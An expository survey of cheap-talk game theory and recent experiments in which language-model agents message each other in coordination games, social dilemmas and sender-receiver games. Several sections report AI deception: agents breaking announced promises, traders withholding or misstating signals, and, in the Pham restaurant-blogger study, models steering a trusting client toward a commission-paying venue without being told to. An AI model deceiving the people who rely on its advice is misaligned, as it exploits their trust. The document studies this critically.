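# Cheap talk, public statements and private messages among AI agents in strategic games

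## What cheap talk is and how a channel can be widened

In game theory, cheap talk means messages that are free to send, bind nobody and leave the game's payoffs unchanged. Economists began studying it in the 1980s to learn how much people can achieve by talking when their interests only partly align. More recently, researchers have asked the same question about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In these experiments, several models, or several copies of one model, play a game as agents and exchange messages before they choose their actions. Some experiments allow one announcement to the whole group, some allow a negotiation over many turns, and some allow a private message to a single recipient. A result for one of these channels may not hold for another.

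### One game, in silence and with a message

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give an example that needs only slight trimming. Susan and Roberto want to eat together tonight, their town has three equally good restaurants, and each of them drives to one in a separate car. If they end up in the same place each gets 3, and otherwise each gets 0. Susan's number comes first:

| | Roberto: Restaurant 1 | Roberto: Restaurant 2 | Roberto: Restaurant 3 |
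|---|---|---|---|
| Susan: Restaurant 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Susan: Restaurant 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Susan: Restaurant 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Susan and Roberto are the players, and the numbers are their payoffs, which measure how much each likes an outcome. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own. Both going to Restaurant 2 is an equilibrium, because either of them would drop from 3 to 0 by going elsewhere, and the same holds for Restaurants 1 and 3. A coordination game is a game with several equilibria in which players gain by settling on the same one. If Susan and Roberto cannot communicate, the payoffs don't favour any one restaurant. If both pick at random, they meet one time in three, for an average payoff of 1.

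Now suppose Susan says in the car park, "I'm off to Restaurant 2." The payoff table doesn't change, and she can still drive to Restaurant 3. But Roberto now has a reason to expect her at Restaurant 2, and if he acts on it both get 3, which triples the average payoff. Farrell and Rabin think the dismissive view of cheap talk rests on a confusion, because talk doesn't affect payoffs directly but people's responses to it do.

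A social dilemma is a harder case for cheap talk, because each player gains by defecting even though all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Farrell and Rabin present as a joint project between Susan and Roberto. They get 7 each if both put in high effort and 6 each if both put in low effort. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Whatever Roberto does, Susan gets 1 more with low effort (8 instead of 7, or 6 instead of 5), and the same is true for him. The only equilibrium is for both to put in low effort, so there is no better equilibrium that messages could help them reach.

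### Costless, non-binding, unverifiable

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication", and the 1996 article keeps all three conditions. Talk is costless if the choice of message does not in itself change the sender's payoff. It is nonbinding if the sender can still take any action afterwards. It is nonverifiable if nobody, including a court, can check the message, so nothing prevents false messages.

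Without the first condition, talk becomes costly signalling, which the economist Michael Spence analysed in the 1970s. An able job applicant might get more education than a less able one would find worthwhile, and the employer learns something about the applicant from that expense. Roberto can still learn from Susan's remark in the car park, even though it involves no expense.

Enforceable commitments fail the second condition. Suppose the two partners in the joint project sign a contract that fines low effort by 2. The slacker's payoff falls from 8 to 6, and the payoff for mutual low effort falls from 6 to 4. High effort is now the better choice whether the other partner makes high effort (7 against 6) or low effort (5 against 4). The contract solves the dilemma by changing the payoffs, which cheap talk cannot do.

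The third condition rules out provable disclosure. In Frechette's (2017) slides on a sender-receiver experiment, only the sender sees whether a ball is red or blue. If messages are verifiable, a sender who sees a red ball can report red or stay silent but cannot report blue, whereas if messages are unverifiable, the sender can report anything. The slides also treat commitment as a matter of degree. The sender publishes a reporting rule and then secretly revises it, and the published rule determines the message only with some probability. Cheap talk is the case where messages are unverifiable and that probability is zero.

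In a repeated game, an agent that lies in the first round may not be believed in the second, and it can lose a lot as a result. The lie still counts as cheap talk because that loss comes from how the other players choose to respond, not from the rules. The same distinction matters for audience costs, the losses someone suffers for backing down in public.

### The babbling equilibrium

Suppose Roberto ignores whatever Susan says and picks a restaurant at random. Her messages can't affect his choice, so she loses nothing by also picking at random and sending messages unrelated to where she is going. Roberto then loses nothing by ignoring them. Neither can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In this babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and everyone ignores them.

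The argument works for practically any game. Take an equilibrium of the silent game, add meaningless messages and listeners who disregard them, and the result is an equilibrium of the game with talk. (It does need the silent game to have an equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin mention one odd counterexample in which it has none of the required kind, and do not think it damages the point.)

They do not find babbling plausible between people who share a language, though. They remark of those who would treat Susan's announcement as noise that "people who think like that tend to eat alone". They instead make the rich-language assumption, under which a listener may disbelieve a message because the speaker has a motive to lie, but will still understand it. The assumption looks reasonable for language models' comprehension, since they have learned from enormous amounts of human text. Theory can't settle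 whether the models act on what they understand, because the same game often has one equilibrium in which talk has no effect and others in which it has a large one.

### Four ways to widen a channel

A channel is the set of rules for who may send messages, to whom, when, and how often. Experimenters can loosen each rule separately, and it helps to know which one they have loosened.

The smallest step in widening a channel is from silence to one message. Even here, having a channel is different from reading messages through it. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. Across four models, 52 of 80 silent games ended in war (65%), against 34 of 80 (42.5%) when the agents could post messages to a shared log. Chupilkin attributes the drop to signalling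 and reciprocity. But 51 of the 52 silent wars and 33 of the 34 wars with messages began in the first period, when the log was still empty because each agent writes its first message in the same reply as its first action. Almost the whole drop therefore occurred before either agent had read a message from the other. The prospect of a channel, or perhaps just the prompt's mention of one, seems to have caused most of the drop, and the content of the messages can explain very little of it.

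A second step is to move from one message to a multi-turn exchange, in which players can answer one another before anyone acts. A game with many rounds doesn't necessarily allow this. Chupilkin's agents can reply to each other only after both have acted, and an attack ends the game before any reply. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents announce their intentions in a fixed order, and each sees the earlier announcements. This is still one message each, so the first speaker can't respond to the fifth. An entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics lists longer communication, consulting more experts and writing a contract as ways for a decision maker to get more information out of an expert. Of these, only longer communication widens an existing channel, because more experts add new speakers and a contract is no longer cheap talk.

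Channels also differ in their audience. Every player can read a public statement, whereas only one chosen recipient can read a private message. *Going Public* (2026), a theoretical paper on group decisions, formalizes the difference. The sender picks a list of messages, one for each recipient, which may differ under private messaging but must all be the same under public messaging. With two possible messages and three recipients, the sender has eight possible lists in private and two in public. With a single recipient, there are two in either case, so the distinction disappears.

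In a game with two players and no onlookers, a "public" message is therefore the same as a "private" one. Chupilkin calls his log public, but its only readers are the two agents who write it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) has pairs of models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model sends a public signal and chooses a private action, but again only the opponent receives the signal. Neither experiment can test the effect of an audience, which requires at least a third player or an onlooker whose reaction matters.

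In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents get 20 tokens each per round and decide how many to put in a pot, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and split equally. Each token returns only 0.32 to its contributor, so this is a social dilemma. Groups played in silence, with public messages only, with private messages only, and with both. Agents contributed something 59% of the time in silence, about 70% with private messages and 92% with public ones. A two-player game can't reveal this gap between private and public messages. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because a public message also reaches four agents instead of one. The figures are also rough, with five runs per setting and no measure of spread.

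The last step in widening a channel is to replace fixed messages with free language. In the narrowest case, agents don't choose their messages. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns each agent an announcement and observes only whether it then acts accordingly. This gives every model the same opportunities to break a promise, but leaves out any skill or restraint in making one. With free language, agents can give reasons, attach conditions and propose rules. One of Chupilkin's GPT-5 agents suggested that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it a round ahead. It could not have proposed this from a menu of "attack" and "do nothing". The available words matter in theory too. Farrell and Rabin describe an employee who would rather not reveal which of two jobs needs doing. An equilibrium in which she always reveals it exists only if the employer takes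 everything she says to mean one job or the other, and it stops being believable once she can say "I won't tell you".

### Plan, message, action

Most experiments with language models record what an agent writes for itself, what it tells the others, and what it does. In the repeated games of Shi and colleagues, for example, each agent starts a round by writing a private plan of two or three sentences, covering its intended action, its announcement and its likely reaction to what others announce. The agents then make their announcements, read everyone else's, and choose their actions. Afterwards each agent rates its trust in the others from 1 to 5, and the program inserts the ratings into the next round's planning prompt. The experiments used three models, six games and various mixed groups, and produced about 126,000 rounds of individual play.

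One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split the bill. If all order the cheap dish each gets 3, if all order the expensive one each gets 2, and a lone diner who orders the expensive dish gets 6.8. An agent might plan "expensive", announce "cheap" and order "expensive". Comparing the three records gives four patterns:

| Announcement matches plan | Action matches announcement | Label |
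|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | fully honest |
| no | yes | intended deceptive |
| yes | no | impulsive deviation |
| no | no | premeditated deception |

Promise-breaking means taking any action other than the one announced, whatever the motive, and includes both impulsive deviation and premeditated deception. The distinction between the two becomes ambiguous when agents have more than two actions. For example, if an agent plans to contribute nothing, announces 5 tokens and gives 2, the deception is premeditated under the paper's formula but not under its verbal definition.

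Comparing an agent's message with its action gives solid evidence, at least when the message names a definite action, because the comparison does not depend on what went on inside the model. The private plan is weaker evidence because it records stated reasons, and both Shi and colleagues and Chupilkin warn that such text may not reflect the process that produced the choice.

Some of the trouble comes from the prompts. Shi and colleagues show each agent its own plan again before it speaks and once more before it acts, so when plan and action agree, it may partly be because the agent is following the text it was just shown. Chupilkin asks for the action first, the message second and the reasoning last. Models write from beginning to end, so an agent that keeps to this order explains a choice it has already written. Seyedin and colleagues put the field for thinking first, so the thinking can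 at least influence the contribution.

Stated reasoning can also leave things out. In the experiment with assigned announcements, Shi and colleagues had another model grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and most of it showed no awareness of breaking a promise. The agents had not written those promises, which may partly explain this. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), researchers at Columbia University and the company MQube Cognition examined the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter model as it reasoned through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Deleting single sentences from the written reasoning changed what the model was likely to write next, and its view of the opponent tended to shift before its choice did. Yet concerns such as fear of exploitation were sometimes detectable in its internal activity when the text did not mention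 them.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares what three models reported about hidden facts of a game with what simple statistical probes could read from their internal activity. The probes were more accurate in four out of five comparisons. The models also often failed to act on that information. The paper estimates that they would have earned higher payoffs in about 95% of games by playing optimally on the beliefs the probes decoded. A log of a model's statements can therefore understate what the model has registered and also be a poor guide to what it will do.

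Asking a model for its reasoning can change the behaviour under study. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model playing a one-shot public goods game cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through fifteen steps of reasoning. An experiment that asked for private plans only in the games with talk could not separate the effect of talking from the effect of planning. Chupilkin avoids this by having his agents fill in the message and reasoning fields in the silent games too, where the program never delivers the message.

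## Costless messages about private information

Susan's remark in the car park told Roberto what she was about to do. Often the useful message concerns a fact that only the speaker knows, such as the condition of a used car or how much money a project needs, and the speaker wants the listener to believe something slightly more favorable to the speaker than the truth. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn in that situation. Economists call their theory the Crawford–Sobel model, and later researchers have tested it on students and on language models.

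### Why only intervals are believable

In the simplest version, the state is a number ω, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees ω and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and picks an action a. The receiver loses (a − ω)², so he wants the action to match the state. The sender loses (a − ω − b)², so she wants the action to be higher than the state by an amount b, her bias. Both know b. With b = 0.05 and a state of 0.40, the receiver wants an action of 0.40 and the sender wants 0.45.

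If he believes whatever number she gives, she reports 0.45. If he expects that and subtracts 0.05, she does better to report 0.50, and if he subtracts 0.10, she reports 0.55. Whatever he subtracts, she gains by exaggerating more than that, so for any bias above zero there is no equilibrium in which he always learns the exact state.

Vaguer reports can work because they prevent the sender from exaggerating slightly. Suppose the sender only says which of several intervals contains the state. The receiver then does best to choose the midpoint of that interval. To raise the action, the sender has to claim the next interval up, which moves the action all the way to that interval's midpoint. If this overshoots what she wants by enough, she prefers to tell the truth.

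A sender whose state lies exactly on a cut point must be indifferent between the two reports, because otherwise senders just to one side of it would want to switch. The positions of the cut points follow from this condition. If the cut point is t and the intervals below and above it have widths L and M, the two reports lead to the actions t − L/2 and t + M/2, whose halfway point is t + (M − L)/4. The sender's ideal action, t + b, must equal this halfway point, so M = L + 4b. Each interval is therefore 4b wider than the one below it.

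If the lowest of N intervals has width L, the widths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Take b = 1/20. The left-hand side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the most the sender can use. The lowest has width (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and the next two have widths of 0.333 and 0.533:

| Report | State lies between | Receiver's action |
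|---|---|---|
| "low" | 0 and 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "middle" | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "high" | 0.467 and 1 | 0.733 |

A sender who sees 0.10 would like an action of 0.15. Saying "low" leads to an action 0.083 below that and saying "middle" leads to one 0.150 above it, so she says "low". A sender at the cut point of 0.133 would like 0.183, which is 0.117 away from either action. Every sender is tempted to report a higher value, so "high" covers more than half of the range. "Low" can be more precise because saying it goes against the sender's interest.

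The vagueness hurts both of them. The receiver's average squared error is 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 under babbling and zero if he learned the exact state. The sender's average loss is always his plus b², or 0.0184 here. It would be only 0.0025 if she could commit to reporting the exact state, but she can't do that with cheap talk.

As the bias grows, the reports get coarser:

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cut points | Receiver's average squared error |
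|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.0132 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.0159 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

When b is 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium. For smaller b, the table gives the maximum number of intervals, and equilibria with fewer intervals, including babbling, also exist. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the sender learns the state. Experimenters therefore usually compare behaviour with that equilibrium.

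### Human senders say too much

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that the behavior of human subjects supported one half of the theory and contradicted the other. Their working paper, Cai and Wang (2003), *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, describes the game. The state is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, the sender names one or more of these numbers, and the receiver picks an action from 1 to 9. The receiver wants the action to match the state, while the sender wants it to equal the state plus d, where d is 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. In theory, the sender can tell the whole truth when d is 0.5, but only babbling, in which messages carry no information, is possible when d is 4.

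As the theory predicts, messages and actions tracked the state less closely as d rose. But both were still clearly related to the state at d = 4, where the theory predicts no relation. For example, when senders sent the message "5", the state was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in 29%, and it averaged 3.25. It would have averaged 5 if senders had been babbling.

A mixture of sender types would explain those two peaks. Some senders always told the truth, so they said "5" when the state was 5. Others named the action they wanted, so they said "5" when the state was 1. Receivers differed too, since some believed the messages and others subtracted d. Cai and Wang could assign about three quarters of their subjects to such types, and they saw no clear sign of learning in a 31-round session. Average payoffs were still close to the equilibrium prediction, apparently because gains and losses from mismatched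 pairs roughly cancelled. Testing the theory on payoffs alone can therefore miss these departures from equilibrium behavior.

Senders may exaggerate because they have to send a number and can't easily say something like "somewhere in the upper half". Minozzi and Woon (2025) tested this in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* with 74 subjects, most of them undergraduates. Some senders chose a number on a slider and others typed whatever they liked. States ran from −100 to 100, and senders wanted the action to be 40 or 80 higher than the state. On the scale used above, those are biases of 0.2 and 0.4. Theory allows two intervals at the smaller bias and only babbling at the larger one.

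Receivers' actions were further from the theory's equilibrium when senders used free text instead of numbers, clearly so at the larger bias. The correlation between state and action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. Players also earned about 50 cents more on average with text, and at the larger bias most of that gain went to senders. So over-communication isn't just an artefact of making people send numbers.

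### Language models as senders

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026) used four language models as senders: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. In each trial, the model saw the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and wrote one short message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. There were three prompts: one was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed honesty. Each combination of model, bias and prompt was run on 200 states, for a total of 12,000 messages.

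The researchers used a statistical procedure, rather than a language model receiver, to estimate the state from each message. It mostly relied on the number in the message, since 98.4% of messages contained one. The researchers then divided the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal slices and measured how well the message identified the right slice. Their measure, normalized mutual information, is 0 when the message reveals nothing and 1 when it identifies the slice every time.

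| Bias b | Language models | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.944 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.894 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.831 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.776 | 0.183 |

The messages became less informative as the bias grew, as in the human experiments, but they remained far more informative than the theory allows. Claude hardly responded to the bias. The models generally gave a precise number rather than a vague message, roughly the hidden state plus their bias. The average upward offset was 0.035 at a bias of 0.04, and 0.077 at 0.08. Minozzi and Woon similarly describe human senders as simply adding an amount to the hidden state.

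"Truthful" is an odd word for this behaviour, because at every positive bias the typical report is false. It fully reveals the state only to a receiver who knows how much to subtract. If the receiver takes the number at face value, ω + b is also the sender's most profitable message, so the behaviour matches that of the human senders who named the action they wanted. Even a receiver who believes the report does better at a bias of 0.12 than he would in the best equilibrium. He is off by about 0.12, for a squared error of about 0.0144, compared with 0.0352 in that equilibrium.

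The honesty and payoff prompts produced nearly equally informative messages. The honesty prompt may still have affected honesty, because informativeness is the same whether a sender reports ω or ω + b. A receiver who has worked out the offset learns the same from both.

The researchers had planned to rely mainly on the number of intervals that the messages implied, but this measure did not show over-revelation. It was about two for every bias, including zero, where the models reported the state almost perfectly. This happened because the counting procedure adds a penalty of about 5.3 for each extra interval. With 200 evenly spread and perfectly accurate reports, going from two intervals to three reduces the squared error by only about 2.3, so the procedure stops at two and cannot detect full honesty. The information measure, which the researchers had planned as a robustness check, is the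 better guide here.

This result also depends on a receiver that can read numbers. When the researchers replaced that receiver with a procedure that compares the general meaning of texts, the average score at positive biases fell to 0.30. The theoretical average is 0.32, so a careless analyst could have mistaken this for a near-perfect match with equilibrium.

The models varied in how well they understood the game. Of 15 test questions about which action each player would want, Claude answered all 15 correctly, GPT-4o 13, Gemini 10 and Llama 1. Llama may just have been repeating the number in its prompt, though the result holds even if Llama is excluded. A payoff-maximising sender should exaggerate more if the receiver starts subtracting the bias. The experiment can't show whether these models would, because they sent only one-shot messages to a statistical procedure.

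### A bias the receiver doesn't know about

In the Crawford–Sobel model, the receiver knows the sender's bias and allows for it. Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, built a game in which the sender's motive is hidden from the receiver. One language model plays Maya, a restaurant blogger in Honolulu, and another plays Alex, a tourist who wants authentic local food. They talk over several turns, Maya recommends one of two restaurants, and Alex chooses. Maya knows that Luau is cheap and authentic, that Coco is overpriced and caters to tourists, and that Coco pays her a 20% commission. Alex's instructions include none of this.

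GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B each played Maya against a model from a different family. In one condition, the prompt ordered Maya to steer Alex towards Coco and to lie if he hesitated, and Gemini and Claude succeeded nearly every time. In the other, the prompt only asked Maya to balance her business needs against her reputation and her client's satisfaction. When Alex fully trusted Maya and both could see past consultations, Claude chose to push Coco in 85% of trials, and three of the four models did so in most trials. When Alex was less trusting, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama pushed Coco in at most half of trials, but succeeded in 95% to 100% of those attempts.

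If Alex had known about the commission, he should have ignored a recommendation of Coco. A Maya who cared only about commission would recommend Coco whichever restaurant was authentic, so her advice would carry no information. The high success rates therefore reflect Alex's lack of suspicion as much as Maya's skill. Alex's prompt also accounts for some of his compliance, because it says that he has little time for research and expects to book a restaurant Maya suggests.

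I'd be cautious about the word "scheming" for the other side as well.

The prompt describes Maya as a blogger whom critics accuse of recommending only her sponsors, so a model that pushes Coco may just be playing that role. Coco also serves some authentic dishes, so a model can recommend it without lying outright. The experiment still shows that these models will act on a hidden conflict of interest without being told to deceive.

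### Talk alongside trade

In a market, receivers can watch the speaker's trades, whereas the receivers so far have had little but the message to go on. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, had language models trade in prediction markets, where a "Yes" share pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes and nothing otherwise. Three signals, each equally likely to be yes or no, determined the answer. Each market had three traders, and each trader privately learned one signal, or two in the hardest version. The traders took turns, one per round, for three, six or nine rounds. Half of the market designs let them post comments that all three could read. In every market, each trader also wrote private notes that only it could read in later rounds.

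Theory predicted that the comments would not change the final price, because trading alone should reveal the traders' information. In the easiest version, the answer is yes if at least two of the three signals are yes, and all three are. Trader 1 sees a yes signal and estimates a 0.75 chance that the answer is yes. Under the pricing rule, a trader who considers only the current round profits most by moving the price to its own estimate, so trader 1 moves it to 0.75. A no signal would have led to a price of 0.25, so the price reveals trader 1's signal. Trader 2 also sees a yes signal, so it knows that at least two signals are yes and moves the price to 1. An honest comment from trader 1 would have told trader 2 nothing new.

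Traders who think further ahead might hide what they know for a while. For these traders, Galanis relies on a theorem that the economist Michael Ostrovsky published in 2012. It applies to "separable" shares, which include those in all four versions of the game. With such shares, whenever the price is uninformative, at least one trader's own estimate differs from it, and that trader can profit by trading, whatever the others have said. In equilibrium, the price therefore reaches the share's true value, with or without comments. Strictly, the theorem assumes unlimited rounds, while these markets had at most nine.

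The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets, with eight models in twelve teams. Comments had no detectable effect on accuracy in the average market, the median market or the worst-performing fifth. Galanis calculates that the design could reliably detect an average effect of about 7% of the standard deviation of the error, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The prediction came true, but the reason behind it held only in the two easier versions. There the median market ended almost exactly at the right answer, which left comments little to improve. The median market's probability for the right answer was only 0.73 in the third version and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest. Prices had not revealed everything in those two versions, so comments had plenty of room to help.

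In the hardest version, the answer is yes if exactly two of the three signals are yes, and each trader sees a different pair. All three signals are yes, so every trader sees two yeses and can't tell whether the third makes the answer yes or no. To work it out from prices, trader 3 has to reason about why trader 2 left the price at 0.5, given what trader 2 could infer from trader 1. If trader 1 had honestly posted its two signals and the others had believed it, both would have known the answer at once. The estimated effect of comments pools all four versions, so it doesn't show how much comments helped in this one. But the overall null result fits traders who fail to share or use information at least as well as it fits the theory's fully rational traders.

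Stronger models did better in an easier version but not in the hardest. In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the second-easiest version, every market came within 0.1 of the truth, up from 69% in the first wave. In the hardest, only 17% did, down from 19%, and two thirds finished near 0.5.

Traders were guarded in their public comments. Across the first wave and a follow-up wave, private notes averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40, and the private note was longer in 94% of cases. Length is a crude measure of secrecy, since the private note had to justify a trade and the comment did not, so Galanis also had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, withheld it or misstated it. Telling traders to maximise profits over all their rounds, rather than just the current one, made no difference to how guarded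 they were. Telling them about the results of the first wave, including that comments don't affect accuracy, widened the gap in length by about 15 words and made withholding or lying more common.

Comments also became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9. Markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, and a trader who won't trade again loses nothing by revealing its signal, so planning could explain a rise in a market's final round. It doesn't explain why the rises at rounds 3 and 6 also appear in nine-round markets, where the trader still has trades to come and should protect its information. The estimated rise in the final round of those markets is, if anything, slightly smaller than the two earlier ones.

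Galanis adds that traders 1 and 2 make their last trades earlier, in rounds 7 and 8 of a nine-round market, and show no significant rise in truthfulness there. This is weaker evidence, because honesty at that point neither hurts nor helps the trader. Trader 3 always makes the trades in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the pattern could reflect either those round numbers or something about going third. Neither explanation would require a trader to work backwards from its own last move.

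## Announcing an action in coordination games and social dilemmas

A report about a hidden fact is already true or false when the sender makes it, but Susan can still make an announcement such as "I'm off to Restaurant 2" true or false after she has spoken. Whether Roberto should believe her therefore depends on what she will want to do once he has responded.

### When to believe an announcement

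Game theorists call a message self-committing if the speaker would want to do what she announced, provided the listener believes her and chooses his best response. They call it self-signalling if she wants him to believe it only when it is true. Susan's remark about the restaurant is both. If Roberto believes her and drives to Restaurant 2, she will want to go there too. And if she were actually going to Restaurant 1, she wouldn't want him at Restaurant 2.

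The stag hunt is harder. It is a coordination game in which the better equilibrium is also the riskier one. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch hares alone. The game theorist Robert Aumann used this version in 1990, with Susan's payoff first:

| | Roberto: stag | Roberto: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Susan: hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In a stag hunt, both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Suppose Susan says "stag". If Roberto believes her, he does best to hunt stag, which gives him 9 rather than 8. Hunting stag is then best for her too, so her message is self-committing. It isn't self-signalling, because she would want him to believe it even if she planned to hunt hare. She would then get 8 if he hunted stag, but only 7 if he competed with her for hares.

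A small change to the payoffs reverses this. Suppose each player gets 8 if both hunt hares, and a player who hunts hares alone gets 7. The equilibria are the same pairs of actions as before, but if Susan plans to hunt hares, she now wants Roberto to do the same, so she has no reason to say "stag" unless she means it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. Suppose Susan tells Roberto "I'll put in high effort" in the joint project from earlier. Even if he believes her, his best response is low effort, and she then does better with low effort too (6 against 5). If he put in high effort anyway, she would get 8 by slacking and 7 by keeping her word. His high effort raises her payoff by 2 whatever she does, so she would make the promise whether or not she meant to keep it, and he learns nothing from it.

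### Aumann's objection and some replies

Theorists disagree about whether a message must be both self-committing and self-signalling to be believed. According to *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007), Farrell held that listeners should believe a self-committing statement and that coordination would then be certain. Aumann required the statement to be self-signalling as well. In his stag hunt, Susan gains if Roberto hunts stag, whatever she plans to do herself, so she will always say "stag". Roberto should therefore act as if she had said nothing. If p is the chance that she hunts stag, he expects 9p from stag and 7 + p from hare, so hunting stag is worth the risk only if p is at least 7/8.

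One reply to Aumann's argument is that it is most convincing if Susan has already decided what to hunt when she speaks. If she speaks first and decides afterwards, and she expects Roberto to believe her when she says "stag", she will want to hunt stag too. Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk will lead people to the better outcome anyway. Experimenters later gave people a variant of this game and let one player in each pair send a message. Pairs coordinated impressively well when senders chose the message before the action, and reversing that order appeared to change what people did.

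The best-known human evidence comes from *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and colleagues, 1992). The safe action paid 800 whatever the other player did, while the risky action paid 1,000 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise. Without messages, nearly all pairs in the later rounds settled on the safe action. Both players chose the risky action in 53% of cases when one could announce an action, and in 91% when both could. Two announcements may have worked so much better than one because a lone speaker has to trust that the listener was persuaded. But these payoffs are a weak test of Aumann's argument, because a player who intends to play safe gets 800 regardless and so gains nothing by luring the other into the risky action.

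Evolutionary game theorists offer a different reply, which *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) describes as a secret handshake. In a population where everyone hunts hares and some possible message is never used, a few newcomers could start sending that message and hunt stag only with partners who send it back. In Aumann's game they earn 7 with the incumbents, like everyone else, and 9 with one another, so they spread. Impostors who copy the handshake and then hunt hares earn only 8 from an honest partner. They do worse than the honest users as long as they make up less than one eighth of those using the handshake, the same threshold Roberto faced. In a prisoner's dilemma, impostors earn more than the people they deceive, so the handshake can't last.

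### One word among four hunters

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models play a stag hunt for three rounds. The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. If all four hunted stag, each got 10. Otherwise the stag hunters got 0 and the hare hunters got 3. In some groups, each model first broadcast one word of its choice to the others.

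In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% with the one-word channel, according to the March 2026 version of the paper. The first version, from October 2025, gave 48.3% for the groups with messages. The later figure is more believable because the first version's results are inconsistent elsewhere. For groups of two same-family pairs with messages, it reported 50% cooperation but an average payoff of 30 points with no variation, which over three rounds is possible only if everyone hunts stag every time. The later version reports 100% cooperation for these groups. Both old figures are half the new ones, so the original calculation probably counted each message as an extra decision.

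The groups of models from the same family cooperated 52.2% of the time even without communicating. Models may predict the actions of a near-copy of themselves more easily, so the benefit of a communication channel depends partly on which models are playing.

In this game a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so a player who announces "stag" and then hunts hare gains nothing from the lie, as in Cooper and colleagues' game. Hunting stag is also less risky than in Aumann's game. It is worthwhile if the chance that all three others join in is at least 30%.

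"Stag" made up 73% of the words in cooperative rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou think it worked better than vaguer words such as "together" because it names the action. That is plausible, but nearly every talking group cooperated, so there were few failures to compare. The prompt for the talking phase told each model that its goal was to send a message that would help it coordinate, and suggested thinking about which word would convince the others. Models in the silent groups got no such encouragement, so the rise to 96.7% combines the effect of the words with the effect of being told to think about coordination.

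The paper also reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview went from 0% to 100% cooperation with cheap talk in a public goods game with punishment, and treats this as evidence about social dilemmas. However, the experimenters multiplied contributions by 4. In the paper's four-player version of the game, each token contributed would return exactly one token to the contributor, so a player would lose nothing by contributing. The game isn't a social dilemma at that multiplier, and the result fits the theory that talk helps players choose among equilibria.

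Free conversation doesn't always help in a stag hunt. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a one-shot version in which a hare hunter gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if not. As in Aumann's game, a hare hunter gains if it says "stag" and the other agent believes it. Each prompt assigned its agent a cooperative or a selfish personality, and neither agent knew the other's. In pairs with one of each, Mistral Large chose stag about half the time under most conditions but only 27% of the time after talking in English. DeepSeek-V3 chose stag 37% of the time after talking in English and more than 80% of the time under every other condition.

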